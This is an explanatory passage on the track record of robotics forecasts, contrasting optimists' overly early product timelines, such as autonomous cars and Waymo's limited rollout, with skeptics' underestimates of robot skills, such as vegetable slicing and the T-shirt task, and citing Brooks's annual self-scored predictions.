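In 2012, much of the car industry expected to have fully autonomous cars ready by 2020, but most manufacturers later gave up, according to Science Focus' *The real reason big tech broke the promise of humanoid robots*. Waymo, which isn't a carmaker, did start offering the public driverless rides in 2020, but only in part of one city, and six years later such rides still reach only a small share of the public. Similarly, a forecast about what robots can do in 2028 could be correct even if few people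 have access to them by then.

Skeptics also have a mixed record. In August 2026, The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* listed chopping vegetables among the simple tasks that robots struggled with. Within weeks, a video showed GPT-6 Astra slicing cucumbers. One video is weak evidence of reliability, but robots also completed the Robot Olympics and XDOF's T-shirt task sooner than experts expected.

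Skeptics were mostly wrong about what AI could learn to do, and optimists were mostly wrong about how soon companies could turn a working machine into a widely used product. Brooks scores his own dated forecasts every January, and *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) includes a section on developments he missed. Few of the executives who predict a ChatGPT moment for robots publish anything comparable.
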